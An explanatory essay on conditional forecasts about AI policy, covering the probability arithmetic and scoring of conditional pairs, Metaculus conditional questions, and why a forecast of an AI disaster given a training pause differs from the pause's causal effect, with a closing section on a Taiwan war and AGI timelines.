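# Conditional forecasts about AI policy and shocks: paired questions and conditional trees

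## What a conditional forecast is and how it is scored

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event happens. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will exist by 2035. She might say 25% if governments impose a pause on training frontier models, the most capable ones, by the end of 2028, and 50% if they do not.

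The pause is the *condition* and AGI by 2035 is the *outcome*. The two forecasts form a *conditional pair*. A *conditional tree* joins several such forecasts, so that nearer events branch towards one distant question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has done much to develop the tree format for AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI's report on the method, calls the distant question the *ultimate question* and the nearer ones *indicator questions*. Its ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The participants included superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Each fork in such a tree is a conditional pair, so the rules for a pair apply at each fork.

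### The arithmetic of a pair

Write A for the condition and B for the outcome. The conditional forecast is then

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The conditional probability is the share of futures with a pause that also have AGI by 2035. If the forecaster thinks a pause is 20% likely and puts this share at 25%, she gives a 5% chance to both a pause and AGI by 2035.

| | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Total |
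|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by 2028 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| No pause by 2028 | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Total | 45% | 55% | 100% |

The bottom row holds her unconditional forecast, 45%. It is the average of the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B|not A) = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45

She can hold other numbers, but any three of the four determine the fourth, unless she gives the same forecast on both branches, in which case the chance of a pause can take any value.

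A set of answers is *incoherent* if no table of this kind can reproduce it. Often three answers are enough to expose the fault, without any figure for the pause. An average of 25% and 50% has to lie between them, so a forecaster who gives those two branches and 60% overall has made a mistake somewhere. If the overall figure does lie between the branches, the three answers imply a probability for the condition:

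P(A) = (P(B|not A) − P(B)) / (P(B|not A) − P(B|A))

If her overall forecast is 45%, the implied chance of a pause is 20%. If it is 30%, the implied chance is 80%, and a forecaster who sees that may well want to revise one of her answers.

Such mismatches don't always come from carelessness. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert whose first, quick answer to an ultimate question is 10%. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of the ultimate question if that event does or does not happen. These estimates combine to 13%. Molly treats the gap as information, because if thinking about the event changed the expert's mind, the event was worth asking about. This is a sensible use of incoherence when the aim is to find out what somebody thinks, but the expert cannot keep both 10% and 13% as a final statement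 of belief.

### Called-off bets

The standard argument against incoherence uses bets, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also based his account of conditional probability on them. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces the idea to a 1928 typescript in which de Finetti imagined someone betting that a coin, if thrown, will show heads. If nobody throws the coin, the bettor cannot claim to have won. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, he gave the example of a bet on a football match, with both bettors agreeing that a draw voids it. A conditional bet therefore has three possible results. The bettor wins if the condition and the outcome both happen, and loses if the condition happens without the outcome. If the condition fails, the bet is void and the bettor gets the money back.

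De Finetti distinguished this from the "if … then" of formal logic, which counts as true whenever its first half is false. In the pause example, the formal-logic statement "if governments impose a pause, AGI will exist by 2035" is false only in the 15% of futures that have a pause and no AGI. Its probability is therefore 85%, nearly all of it from futures with no pause, while the conditional forecast is 25%.

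The formula can be derived from the prices of called-off bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI exists by 2035, but is fully refunded if there is no pause. At a forecast of 25%, it costs $25. A buyer could get the same payoffs from two ordinary tickets, one that pays $100 if there is both a pause and AGI, and one that pays $25 if there is no pause. The second costs $20, because the forecaster thinks "no pause" is 80% likely. Since the payoffs are the same in every case, the two tickets together should also cost $25, which leaves $5 for the first. The probability of both a pause and AGI is therefore 5%, or 25% of 20%. De Finetti proved the general result in a lecture published in 1937, by writing the bettor's gain in each of the three cases as a linear equation in the stakes. In Baratgin's account of the proof, unless P(A and B) equals P(B|A) × P(A), someone can choose the stakes so as to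 win in every case.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti's word "incoherent" originally described degrees of belief that leave a person open to one. The forecaster who gives AGI a 25% chance if there is a pause, 50% if there is none, and 60% overall is open to one. A bookmaker sells her a plain $100 ticket on AGI for $60 and buys the two called-off tickets from her for $25 and $50. She owes whatever she collects on the plain ticket to the holder of the called-off ticket that remains in force, so her net result depends only on the prices. She loses $35 if a pause comes, because she paid $60 and kept $25, and $10 if none comes, because she kept $50.

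If her overall forecast lies between her two conditional forecasts but isn't their weighted average, the bookmaker needs one more bet, on the pause itself. Suppose she gives the pause a 20% chance and forecasts 25% if it happens, 50% if it doesn't, and 40% overall, when the weighted average is 45%. The bookmaker buys the plain ticket from her for $40 and sells her both called-off tickets. He also buys from her, for $5, a ticket that pays $25 if the pause happens. She loses $5 whatever happens, which matches the five-point gap between her overall forecast and the weighted average.

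There are well-known objections to deriving a rule of rational belief from this sure loss. Nobody has to accept the bets, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of each would give the incoherent forecaster a sure gain. These objections have less force in a forecasting tournament, where entrants have already agreed to be scored.

### Scoring the branch that happens

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, with 1 for an outcome that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. For a conditional forecast p, the penalty is

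A × (B − p)²

where A and B each take the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the condition fails, A is 0 and the penalty vanishes, just as the bet did. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, set the two definitions side by side, the fair price of a called-off bet and the penalty that applies only if the condition holds. They cite de Finetti's proof that a person who wants to be coherent in both senses must give the same forecasts for both purposes.

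A score that may never apply could look like an invitation to game it. In fact the best report stays where it was. Suppose the forecaster believes 25% and reports p. If a pause comes, her expected penalty is

0.25 × (1 − p)² + 0.75 × p² = 0.1875 + (p − 0.25)²

which is smallest at p = 0.25. If no pause comes, the penalty is zero whatever she wrote. Looking ahead, she multiplies the whole expression by the 20% chance of a pause, and that does not move its lowest point. Schervish and colleagues state the general result for any *strictly proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The calculation does assume that her forecast has no influence on whether the pause happens.

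Because the expected penalty is multiplied by the probability of the condition, a forecaster has less incentive to report her true belief when the condition is unlikely. If a pause were certain, reporting 50% when she believes 25% would add 0.0625 to her expected penalty. At a 20% chance of a pause it adds 0.0125, and at a 1% chance about 0.0006. Schervish and colleagues note that coherence places no restriction on a forecast whose condition has zero probability. A forecaster short of time thus has little reason to spend it on an unlikely branch, even if a government is asking about that branch.

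Incoherent forecasts lose points as well as money. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows that for any incoherent set of ordinary forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. De Finetti's version, which uses the Brier score, also covers conditional forecasts. For example, forecasts of 60% overall, 25% with a pause and 50% without are beaten by 54%, 31% and 56%, which imply an 8% chance of a pause. The penalties below add the score on the overall forecast to the score on whichever branch happens.

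| What happens | Penalty for 60 / 25 / 50 | Penalty for 54 / 31 / 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, AGI | 0.7225 | 0.6877 |
| Pause, no AGI | 0.4225 | 0.3877 |
| No pause, AGI | 0.4100 | 0.4052 |
| No pause, no AGI | 0.6100 | 0.6052 |

The rival set scores better because of arithmetic alone, not because it reflects more knowledge of AI or governments. The argument also doesn't depend on squaring the gap. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that every bounded, continuous and strictly proper scoring rule picks out the same coherent conditional forecasts as the betting argument.

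A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met. If governments impose a pause in 2027, the forecaster's 25% will be scored by 2035, but her 50% never will, and replacing it with 5% or 95% would not change her points. A policymaker is likely to care most about the difference between the two numbers, which cannot be scored because one of the two conditions always fails. With a record of several hundred pairs, one can check whether the outcomes she put at 25% happened about a quarter of the time when the conditions were met, but trusting her other forecasts still requires extrapolating from those cases to ones where the conditions failed.

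### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores its users' probability forecasts, has offered conditional pairs since February 2023. According to its help page, whoever creates a pair picks two existing yes-or-no questions, a "Parent" that supplies the condition and a "Child" that supplies the outcome. Users see the two branches, "if Yes" and "if No", next to each other. Both branches settle automatically when the Parent and the Child do. The pair uses the two questions' existing resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened, so it inherits any flaw in their wording.

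Metaculus's help page gives an example about rain on two successive days. It rains on the first day, so the Parent question resolves Yes and Metaculus annuls the "if No" branch, which means it cancels the branch without a score. The next day is dry, so the "if Yes" branch resolves No and is scored like any ordinary question. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. It resolves a question as "ambiguous", also without a score, when what happened remains too uncertain.

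Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the note that launched the feature, used a business example. The Parent was whether Microsoft's Bing search engine would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the Child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave the Child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it did not. If Bing had fallen short and Alphabet's value had dropped below $1 trillion, the 44% would have been scored as a forecast on a question that resolved Yes, and the 56% would not have been scored.

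The averaging rule implies that an overall forecast for Alphabet should have been between 44% and 56%, but Metaculus does not enforce this. Each community figure is a separate median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and different people may answer the different questions. Even if each person's forecasts are consistent, the medians may not be. Inconsistent community figures are therefore weak evidence that any one forecaster made a mistake.

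Metaculus also uses a different score, which, according to its *Scores FAQ*, is based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule is strictly proper too, so forecasters still maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. In the FAQ's example, a user who believes an event is 80% likely can expect to gain 28 points by reporting 80%, gain 21 by reporting 90%, and lose 34 by reporting 99%. Metaculus has also announced pairs in which the Child is a continuous quantity and users enter a probability distribution for each branch, although the general help page still describes both questions as yes-or-no.

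Metaculus ran a tournament for conditional pairs, the *Conditional Cup*, from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. It released one new pair a week and planned about 60 in all; the tournament page lists 50 questions. Entrants forecast both branches of every pair, knowing that at most one would be scored.

The most ambitious set of AI pairs on Metaculus is *Conditional Trees*, a series that FRI opened in August 2024. Its ultimate question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Users can forecast that question, four indicator questions, and four conditional pairs, each linking one indicator to the ultimate question. The series ends on 1 July 2100, so a forecaster who is right about a branch that isn't annulled may wait most of a century to receive points.

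In its launch note, Metaculus suggested pairing events when one leads to the other or when a single factor is likely to drive both. It also hoped that pairs would help people measure the impact of policy decisions. A reader may likewise want to learn either of two things from the 25% and the 50%. The first is how much to revise the chance of AGI by 2035 on learning in 2028 that governments have imposed a pause, treating that news as evidence about which world we are in. The second is how much imposing a pause would itself change that chance.

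## A pause and an AI disaster: correlation and effect in one pair of forecasts

A conditional forecast answers the first question, while a policymaker usually needs an answer to the second. The two answers can point in opposite directions. In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, published an example where the two are easy to confuse. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a member of the firm takes the position of a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on frontier training, and asks Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for a conditional pair. The condition was a US legislative pause before the end of 2026, and the outcome was an event, caused mainly by AI, that does more than $1 billion of damage.

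Opus 5 gave a billion-dollar AI disaster about a 62% chance if the pause passed and about an 8% chance if it did not. The writer suggests that most people would conclude that a pause makes such a disaster roughly eight times as likely.

Opus 5's written reasoning does not support that conclusion. The model gave the pause a 1.5% chance, since a Republican Congress and an executive that favoured rapid AI development would both have to change course within weeks. A pause would therefore suggest that something, most probably a sudden shock, had "snapped the political system hard enough" to change their positions. That shock would explain both the damage and the law. The 62% mostly reflects the kind of world in which Congress would pass a pause, and only slightly the expected effects of the pause itself.

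FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer and blames the question. The figures deserve little weight because they are one model's answer, in a post introducing a product the firm offers as a remedy for such mistakes. The post also labels the two forecasts "safety legislation", although a milder safety law would be more likely than a pause and would need less of a shock to pass. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Metaculus comparison from May 2026, before Opus 5, in which standard commercial models were approaching the site's community forecast but were still far from the level of its professional forecasters. But the problem doesn't depend on Opus 5 being accurate. Anyone who thinks a pause this soon would probably follow a disaster has reason to give a higher figure with the pause than without it, even if she is sure that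 pausing makes AI safer.

### Rebuilding the pair from invented numbers

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. They reproduce Opus 5's three answers, but Opus 5 did not supply them and they are not estimates.

Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening. Congress has a 45% chance of passing a pause after a shock and a 0.6% chance otherwise. A shock causes a billion dollars of damage whether or not Congress passes a pause. Without a shock, the risk of such damage is 7% if there is no pause, and a pause halves it to 3.5%. In 100,000 futures, these probabilities give the following counts.

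| | Futures | Futures with a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 900 | 900 |
| Shock, no pause | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| No shock, pause | 588 | 21 |
| No shock, no pause | 97,412 | 6,819 |

A pause passes in 1,488 of the 100,000 futures (1.5%), and 921 of those (62%) contain a disaster. Of the 98,512 futures without a pause, 7,919 (8%) contain a disaster. These two percentages match Opus 5's pair of forecasts, although in this invented world a pause never causes damage and often prevents it.

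The effect of the pause is the difference in risk between imposing it in all 100,000 futures and blocking it in all of them, with everything that came before unchanged. If it were imposed, the 2,000 shocks would still happen. In the other 98,000 futures the risk would be 3.5%, which adds 3,430 disasters, for a total of 5,430. If it were blocked, there would be 8,860 disasters. Imposing the pause therefore lowers the risk from about 8.9% to 5.4%.

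The 5.4% is an *interventional forecast*, the probability of the outcome if someone brought about the condition from outside and changed nothing earlier. The usual notation is P(B|do(A)), where "do" marks the difference between making A happen and learning that it has happened. With S for the shock, the two forecasts are

P(B|A) = P(S|A) × P(B|A, S) + P(not S|A) × P(B|A, not S) = 0.605 × 1 + 0.395 × 0.035 = 0.62

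P(B|do(A)) = P(S) × P(B|A, S) + P(not S) × P(B|A, not S) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.035 = 0.054

Both lines use the same risks, 100% after a shock and 3.5% otherwise, and differ only in the probability of a shock. That probability is 60.5% among futures with a pause, but it stays at 2% if the pause is imposed from outside.

The 62% and 8% are also consistent with a pause that increases the risk, so they aren't a sign that pauses work. Suppose a pause doubles the risk in worlds without a shock, from 7% to 14%, perhaps because development moves to less careful developers abroad. Suppose also that the pause is 42% likely after a shock and 0.67% likely otherwise. The two forecasts are again 62% and 8%, and the chance of a pause is again 1.5%, but now imposing the pause raises the risk from 8.9% to 15.7%. Nobody can tell from Opus 5's three figures which of these scenarios, if either, they reflect.

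### A pause that seems to make no difference

The strange result in the disaster example gives readers a reason to look for an explanation, but the same problem can produce a pair of AI timeline forecasts that looks unremarkable.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to progress fast (the "fast world") or slowly (the "slow world"), and that nobody yet knows which. Fast progress alarms governments, so a pause is 30% likely in the fast world and 5% likely in the slow one. In the fast world, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 80% without a pause and 50% with one. In the slow world, the figures are 20% and 10%. The next table shows 2,000 futures.

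| | Futures | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, pause | 300 | 150 |
| Fast progress, no pause | 700 | 560 |
| Slow progress, pause | 50 | 5 |
| Slow progress, no pause | 950 | 190 |

AGI arrives by 2035 in 155 of the 350 futures with a pause (44%) and in 750 of the 1,650 without one (45%). Yet the chance of AGI would be 50% if no future had a pause and 30% if every future did. A pause delays AGI in both worlds, but it happens mostly in the world where AGI was more likely to arrive soon, so the rates with and without a pause are nearly equal.

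FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for the firm's customers, advises that if the forecasts for the two branches are nearly identical, the condition does not bear on the outcome. On these numbers, a government that followed this advice would dismiss a policy that changes the outcome's probability by 20 percentage points. The advice is right only in the narrower sense that someone who learns nothing except that governments have imposed a pause has almost no reason to change her forecast of AGI.

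### When the two forecasts agree

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives two requirements for treating a gap between conditional forecasts as an effect. The outcome B must not influence the condition A, and no third factor may influence both. If both requirements hold, P(B|A) equals P(B|do(A)).

Dynomight illustrates the first with a climate treaty. A treaty that does nothing could still be more common in worlds where emissions rise, because the frightening effects on the climate lead voters to demand one. Causation could also run backwards in the disaster question. FutureSearch's description of the outcome has no start date, so an AI accident in November that provoked a pause in December would count. The accident would then be both the shock that led to the pause and the disaster being forecast, so the outcome would have caused the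 condition.

The second requirement rules out a *common cause*, such as fast progress in the timelines example. The character of the decision-makers can also be a common cause, though a less obvious one. In 2022 a market in internet points gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Dynomight calculated a 5.4% chance without a no-fly zone, using the overall chance of 6% and a 5% chance that NATO would declare one. Dynomight thinks the difference is probably due to the risk of clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, which is the natural explanation. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might take other dangerous steps, such as sending tanks. Similarly, a vote for a pause could reveal that legislators had seen alarming evidence about AI that the public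 had not.

Both requirements can be stated as one formal rule about a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A *back-door path* is a route from the condition to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the condition, whether that arrow comes from a common cause or from the outcome itself. If there are no such paths, observing the condition has the same effect on a forecast as bringing it about. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) states this rule, which is part of do-calculus, a system the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995.

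At the other extreme, *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a case in which a common cause always produces both events and neither happens without it. Observing one event then makes the other certain, but causing it by outside intervention doesn't change the other's probability. If pauses always followed shocks and never happened otherwise, the forecast of disaster given a pause would be 100%, even if the pause had no effect.

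One way to test a forecasting method is to apply it to a case where the condition has no effect and see whether the method reports none. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) applies this test to conditional forecasts. It imagines seven equally likely states of the world and assumes that the winner of a US presidential election, Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush, has no influence on whether North Korea attacks an American city. The chance of an attack is 2 in 7 no matter which candidate someone puts in office. But the fall of Kim Jong-un would remove the threat and, in this example, also make a Bush victory more likely. As a result, the conditional forecasts are 1 in 3 if Clinton wins and 1 in 4 if Bush wins, and a voter who relied on them would choose Bush even though the choice doesn't change the risk.

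A reader of that post objected that the difference would disappear if everyone knew before the election whether Kim had fallen. That is correct, but Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the forecast comes first, the common cause becomes known later, and the decision comes last. The economist Robin Hanson describes the same sequence in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* and thinks good design can usually avoid the problem. A shock that has already happened does not distort today's forecast, because the forecaster takes it into account in both branches, but a shock that might happen between the forecast and the vote can.

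For this reason, the safest condition is an *exogenous event*, whose causes have nothing to do with the outcome. A pause on AI training is close to the opposite, because governments would impose it in response to what AI was doing. A war might come closer to being exogenous.

### Four remedies, tried on a pause

Dynomight describes several ways to estimate a causal effect from conditional forecasts, most of them borrowed from statistics. Four can be tried on the question of whether a pause would reduce the risk of a disaster.

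*Timing.* A question can require that the condition come before the outcome, since later events can't cause earlier ones. Dynomight's example is a forecast of a company's share price in two years if the board fires the chief executive next month. The later price can't cause the firing, but the two could still have a common cause. For example, a billionaire who has just bought the company might hate the chief executive and plan to fire him and then ruin the company. The share price would then be lower in the worlds where the board fires him, even if he is terrible at his job.

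A question about a pause could count only damage that happens after the law takes effect. The original shock in the invented example would then no longer count. But a shock may also be evidence that current AI systems are dangerous and that more damage is coming. If the risk of a further disaster after a shock is 30% without a pause and 15% with one, and everything else stays the same, the two forecasts become about 10% with a pause and 7% without. They are far less misleading than 62% and 8%, but they still make a pause look as if it raises the risk, when in this example it halves the risk in every world.

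Hanson's version of the timing remedy also shortens the gap between forecast and decision. In *Decision Selection Bias* he recommends making clear when the decision will be made and letting the people who decide, or who know what the deciders know, take part in the forecast. On the morning of a vote, forecasters would know whether there had been a shock. In the first invented example, with no shock, they would give 3.5% if the pause passed and 7% if it failed, and the difference is the pause's true effect in that world. Legislators might still know things from secret briefings that forecasters don't. A forecast on the morning of the vote also comes too late to help anyone decide whether to spend a year campaigning for the law.

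*Controls.* The forecaster can instead answer separately for each state of the common cause. In the invented example, she would give 100% and 100% for worlds with a shock, and 3.5% and 7% for worlds without one. Weighting these answers by the chances of a shock (2%) and no shock (98%), as in the formula for P(B|do(A)), gives 5.4% and 8.9%. Anders_H uses the same formula for his election, with the fall of Kim in place of the shock.

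This works perfectly when there is one common cause and everybody agrees what it is. For a real pause, other common causes would include the speed of AI progress, public opinion, relations with China and the next election. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, each needing its own pair of forecasts. A commenter on Anders_H's post replied that the number need not grow so fast if few of the factors influence each other. Even then, the branch that matters most in the example above, a pause without a shock, happens in only 0.6% of futures, and forecasters have little incentive to work on such an unlikely condition.

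Estimating the effect of a pause also requires choosing what to control for. According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), a simple algorithm can choose the right factors from a diagram of the causes. But someone has to draw the diagram first. Anders_H expects forecasters to disagree about which common causes matter, and to change their minds before the question closes. Dynomight adds that the controls must include everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, and nothing that follows from them. For example, a pause works by reducing the number of large training runs, so comparing worlds with the same number of runs in 2027 would hide most of what the pause does.

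*Natural experiments.* Hanson has suggested election forecasts that count only if the vote is almost even, so that the winner is close to random. For a pause, forecasters would compare worlds in which the law passes the Senate by one vote with worlds in which it fails by one vote. Those worlds should have had much the same shocks and rate of progress up to the vote. For legislation, this is the most promising of the four remedies because it doesn't require changing how the government works.

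This comparison has two weaknesses. First, Dynomight notes that a close result can itself have consequences, such as riots after a disputed election. A pause that passed by one vote might face weak enforcement and an early repeal, so the forecast would be a poor guide to the effects of a pause with broad support. Second, the comparison applies only to worlds in which a pause comes close to passing, which by Opus 5's reasoning are mostly worlds that have just had a shock. In the first invented example, a pause does no good in those worlds. The natural experiment would correctly show no effect there, but it would miss the halving of risk in all other worlds.

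*Randomization.* If a coin toss decides whether to impose the pause, nothing else, including a shock, can influence the choice, and the conditional forecast equals the interventional one. Dynomight regards this as the remedy that always works. Occasional randomization is enough, such as rolling a 20-sided die and tossing the coin only on a 20, though this matters more for betting markets. But no legislature will decide a national pause by lot, even occasionally, and Dynomight hopes that NATO does not decide on a no-fly zone that way. Anders_H points out that political questions often concern a single event for a whole country, so a trial is impossible. A regulator could draw lots to decide which developers face an extra audit, and forecasts conditional on the result would have a causal meaning, but only about the effect of audits, not of a pause.

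### Asking for the effect directly

An easier approach is to ask people what they think the effect is. *Predictions as Public Works Project*, an essay on Metaculus's plans, proposes this as a way to avoid the common-cause problem. But nobody can settle such a question, because only one of the two branches happens.

FutureSearch's product, the *decision forecast*, works in a similar way. The user names an outcome and a set of alternatives, for example donating $0, $100 or $1,000 to an organization. The firm then gives its AI forecaster a standard paragraph of instructions, which tells it to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will decide soon, and to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster should count every consequence of the decision, including other people's reactions. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the documentation for the tool, adds that the forecast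 should reason about what the choice would cause, never about what it would reveal. The method uses no causal diagram or list of controls.

According to FutureSearch, the answer to a conditional question reflects cause and effect only if one specific person makes the decision and supplies the context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to undo. The firm says it drew these conditions from experience with failed questions rather than from theory, but they fit the theory fairly well. If a committee decides, a forecaster wonders what might have persuaded its members, and that could be a common cause of the decision and the outcome. If the decision is far off, a shock could come first. And if the decider explains her situation and reasons, the forecaster learns less from the choice itself.

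National legislation fails most of this list:

- *One decider.* Congress has hundreds of members, and a president can veto what they pass.
- *Context.* A policymaker can describe her own position, but she can't supply the reasons of everyone else who votes, so the requirement is met only in part.
- *A decision soon.* The deadline in the Opus 5 example was weeks away, which sounds soon, but no vote was scheduled in the question and a few weeks were enough for Opus 5 to imagine a shock. A pause by the end of 2028 fails outright.
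- *Hard to undo.* Congress can repeal a pause. It can also pass next year what it rejected this year, so "no pause" in 2026 may turn into a pause in 2027.

FutureSearch says it did not fix the example. Its user instructions, *Forecast a Decision*, are less careful. They recommend the tool whenever the condition is someone's decision, and they list regulators and governments as possible deciders.

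The policymaker in the story would do better to ask how her support for the pause would change the risk of a disaster, because she decides only whether to back the pause, not whether it passes. She alone makes that choice and knows her reasons for it, so her support is not evidence of a shock if there hasn't been one. Her support would have a much smaller effect than the pause itself. If it raised the chance of passage from 1.5% to 2%, and a pause reduced the risk of a disaster by 3.5 percentage points, she would lower that risk by less than 0.02 points.

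Grants to charities meet all four requirements, and FutureSearch has tried the method on them at some length. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 proposals on AI safety, each forecast at three levels of funding. The forecasts cost $57 in total. The outcome was whether an outside body would make costly use of the work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the test was whether 250 parliamentarians would sign its public statements. The forecast was 39% with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a grant of $171,000 raised the forecast only from 78% to 81%.

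These forecasts look sensible and address the right question, but there is little evidence that the differences between them are accurate. FutureSearch has tested its forecaster on thousands of ordinary questions, which shows skill at predicting what will happen, but not at estimating the effect of a grant. None of the grant forecasts can be settled before the end of 2028, and even then each charity will have received only one amount of money, so the forecasts for other amounts can't be checked. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to a standard AI agent with the same instructions. Without a grant, the agent gave ControlAI a 55% chance, against FutureSearch's 39%, and the GPAI Policy Lab a 28% chance, against 11%. These gaps of 16 and 17 points are a reason to be cautious about the claim that a full grant would add 16 points to the GPAI Policy Lab's chances.

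Even a perfect forecaster would need to know what kind of pause A stands for before estimating P(B|do(A)). The effect of a donation depends on whether the gift is public and whether the donor will also give advice, though FutureSearch's writer admits to having once thought it was single and well defined. "Impose a pause" is even vaguer. A pause that came without a shock, under an executive opposed to it, might have exemptions and few inspectors, while a pause after a disaster might have strong public support and allies who copied it.

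### Why the correlation can still be useful

Opus 5's 62% can still be a good forecast for someone who can't influence whether a pause happens. An insurer with policies on AI accidents has no say in whether Congress passes one. If it learns only that a pause has passed, then under the first set of invented numbers it should raise its estimate of a billion-dollar disaster from about 9% to 62%. Using the interventional figure of 5.4% because pauses make AI safer would be an expensive mistake. FutureSearch accepts that people sometimes want the correlation, and its product keeps ordinary conditional forecasts for conditions that the user can only observe. Dynomight, who returned to the subject in 2025 with *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, would like to see more conditional markets, provided that people treat the prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically.

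An insurer that learned of a pause would usually also know from the news whether there had been a shock, and should use the row of the table that applies. If there had been a shock, the disaster was already certain and the pause adds no information. If there had not, the pause is good news and the risk is 3.5%. The 62% is most useful beforehand, to someone planning for several possible futures who wants to know what else is likely to be true in the ones with a pause.

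## War over Taiwan and the date of AGI

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including nearly all of those used to train frontier AI models. China has claimed the island since 1949, long before the race to build AGI. A war over Taiwan could therefore have a large effect on AI but mostly unrelated causes, which would make it a better condition than a pause for estimating effects. However, the existing questions are loosely worded or leave AI out, and the most detailed estimate assumes that AI progress itself makes war more likely.

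### A bet on whether war would speed up AI

*Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write. In December 2025 the price was 18%, so traders thought a war was more likely to delay AGI than bring it closer. Only 15 people had traded, and they had apparently staked a total of 627 units of the site's currency, less than the 1,000 that new users are offered.

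The market is void if there is no war. If there is one, the market's creator plans to use a Metaculus question on the date of the first general AI system, presumably by checking whether the forecast date moves earlier or later. If that question has already resolved, the creator will look for another measure. The creator is also open to changing these rules. The purpose is to learn whether the damage to the chip supply would be larger than the boost from military research.

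Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) describe the damage in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI, and they wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They put Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at 92% in 2019, and say that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made all the advanced AI chips of 2023. TSMC's factories need a constant flow of chemicals, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States, and its chairman, Mark Liu, has said that an invasion would leave them inoperable. Even a quick and bloodless takeover would therefore stop most production if trade sanctions followed. If there were fighting, either army or the factories' own staff might destroy them.

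The argument for a speed-up is that governments at war fund research they otherwise wouldn't. One commenter on the market doubts that the extra research would outweigh the chip shortage, because the war would probably be too short. Governments also can't buy chips that nobody is making. Military spending would help most if a government pooled the chips that rival developers already own into a single project. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect armies to take chips away from AGI research, but a government that regarded AGI as a weapon might give that research more chips.

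Given these arguments, a delay seems more likely. The 18% price is harder to interpret because traders are betting on how the Metaculus forecast will move.

### Using a forecast that moves anyway

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, recorded the Metaculus forecast for AGI on 15 March 2026 as September 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. If a war then delayed AGI by two years and nothing else changed, the forecast should move to September 2034.

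Forecasts of this kind can move much further than that without a war over Taiwan. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the Metaculus date for a weaker form of general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, a shift of more than 16 years. That year was unusual and the weaker question has an easier standard, so the shift doesn't measure how much the main forecast normally varies. But it shows that reactions to new AI models could easily obscure a war's effect.

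Suppose a trader is certain that a war would delay AGI by two years. She also expects other news to move the forecast in either direction before the creator checks it, and she thinks these shifts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.2 years. There is then about an 18% chance that other news outweighs the delay and the forecast date moves earlier. The market price is therefore consistent with every trader being sure that war slows AI down.

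The forecast can also move without news, because the earliest dates drop out as they pass without AGI. If forecasters think AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hasn't arrived before, the median stays the same number of years away, so its date moves one year later every year. Comparing the median date at the time of an invasion with the median date a year afterward would then show a one-year delay even if the war had no effect.

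A third problem is that forecasters may already have allowed for a war. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026, with 938 traders. If AGI forecasters also put the chance at 32%, and expect an invasion to delay AGI by two years, their average date already includes about eight months of that delay. The outbreak of war would add only the other 16 months. Forecasters would add some of those before the war began, because preparations for an invasion are hard to hide.

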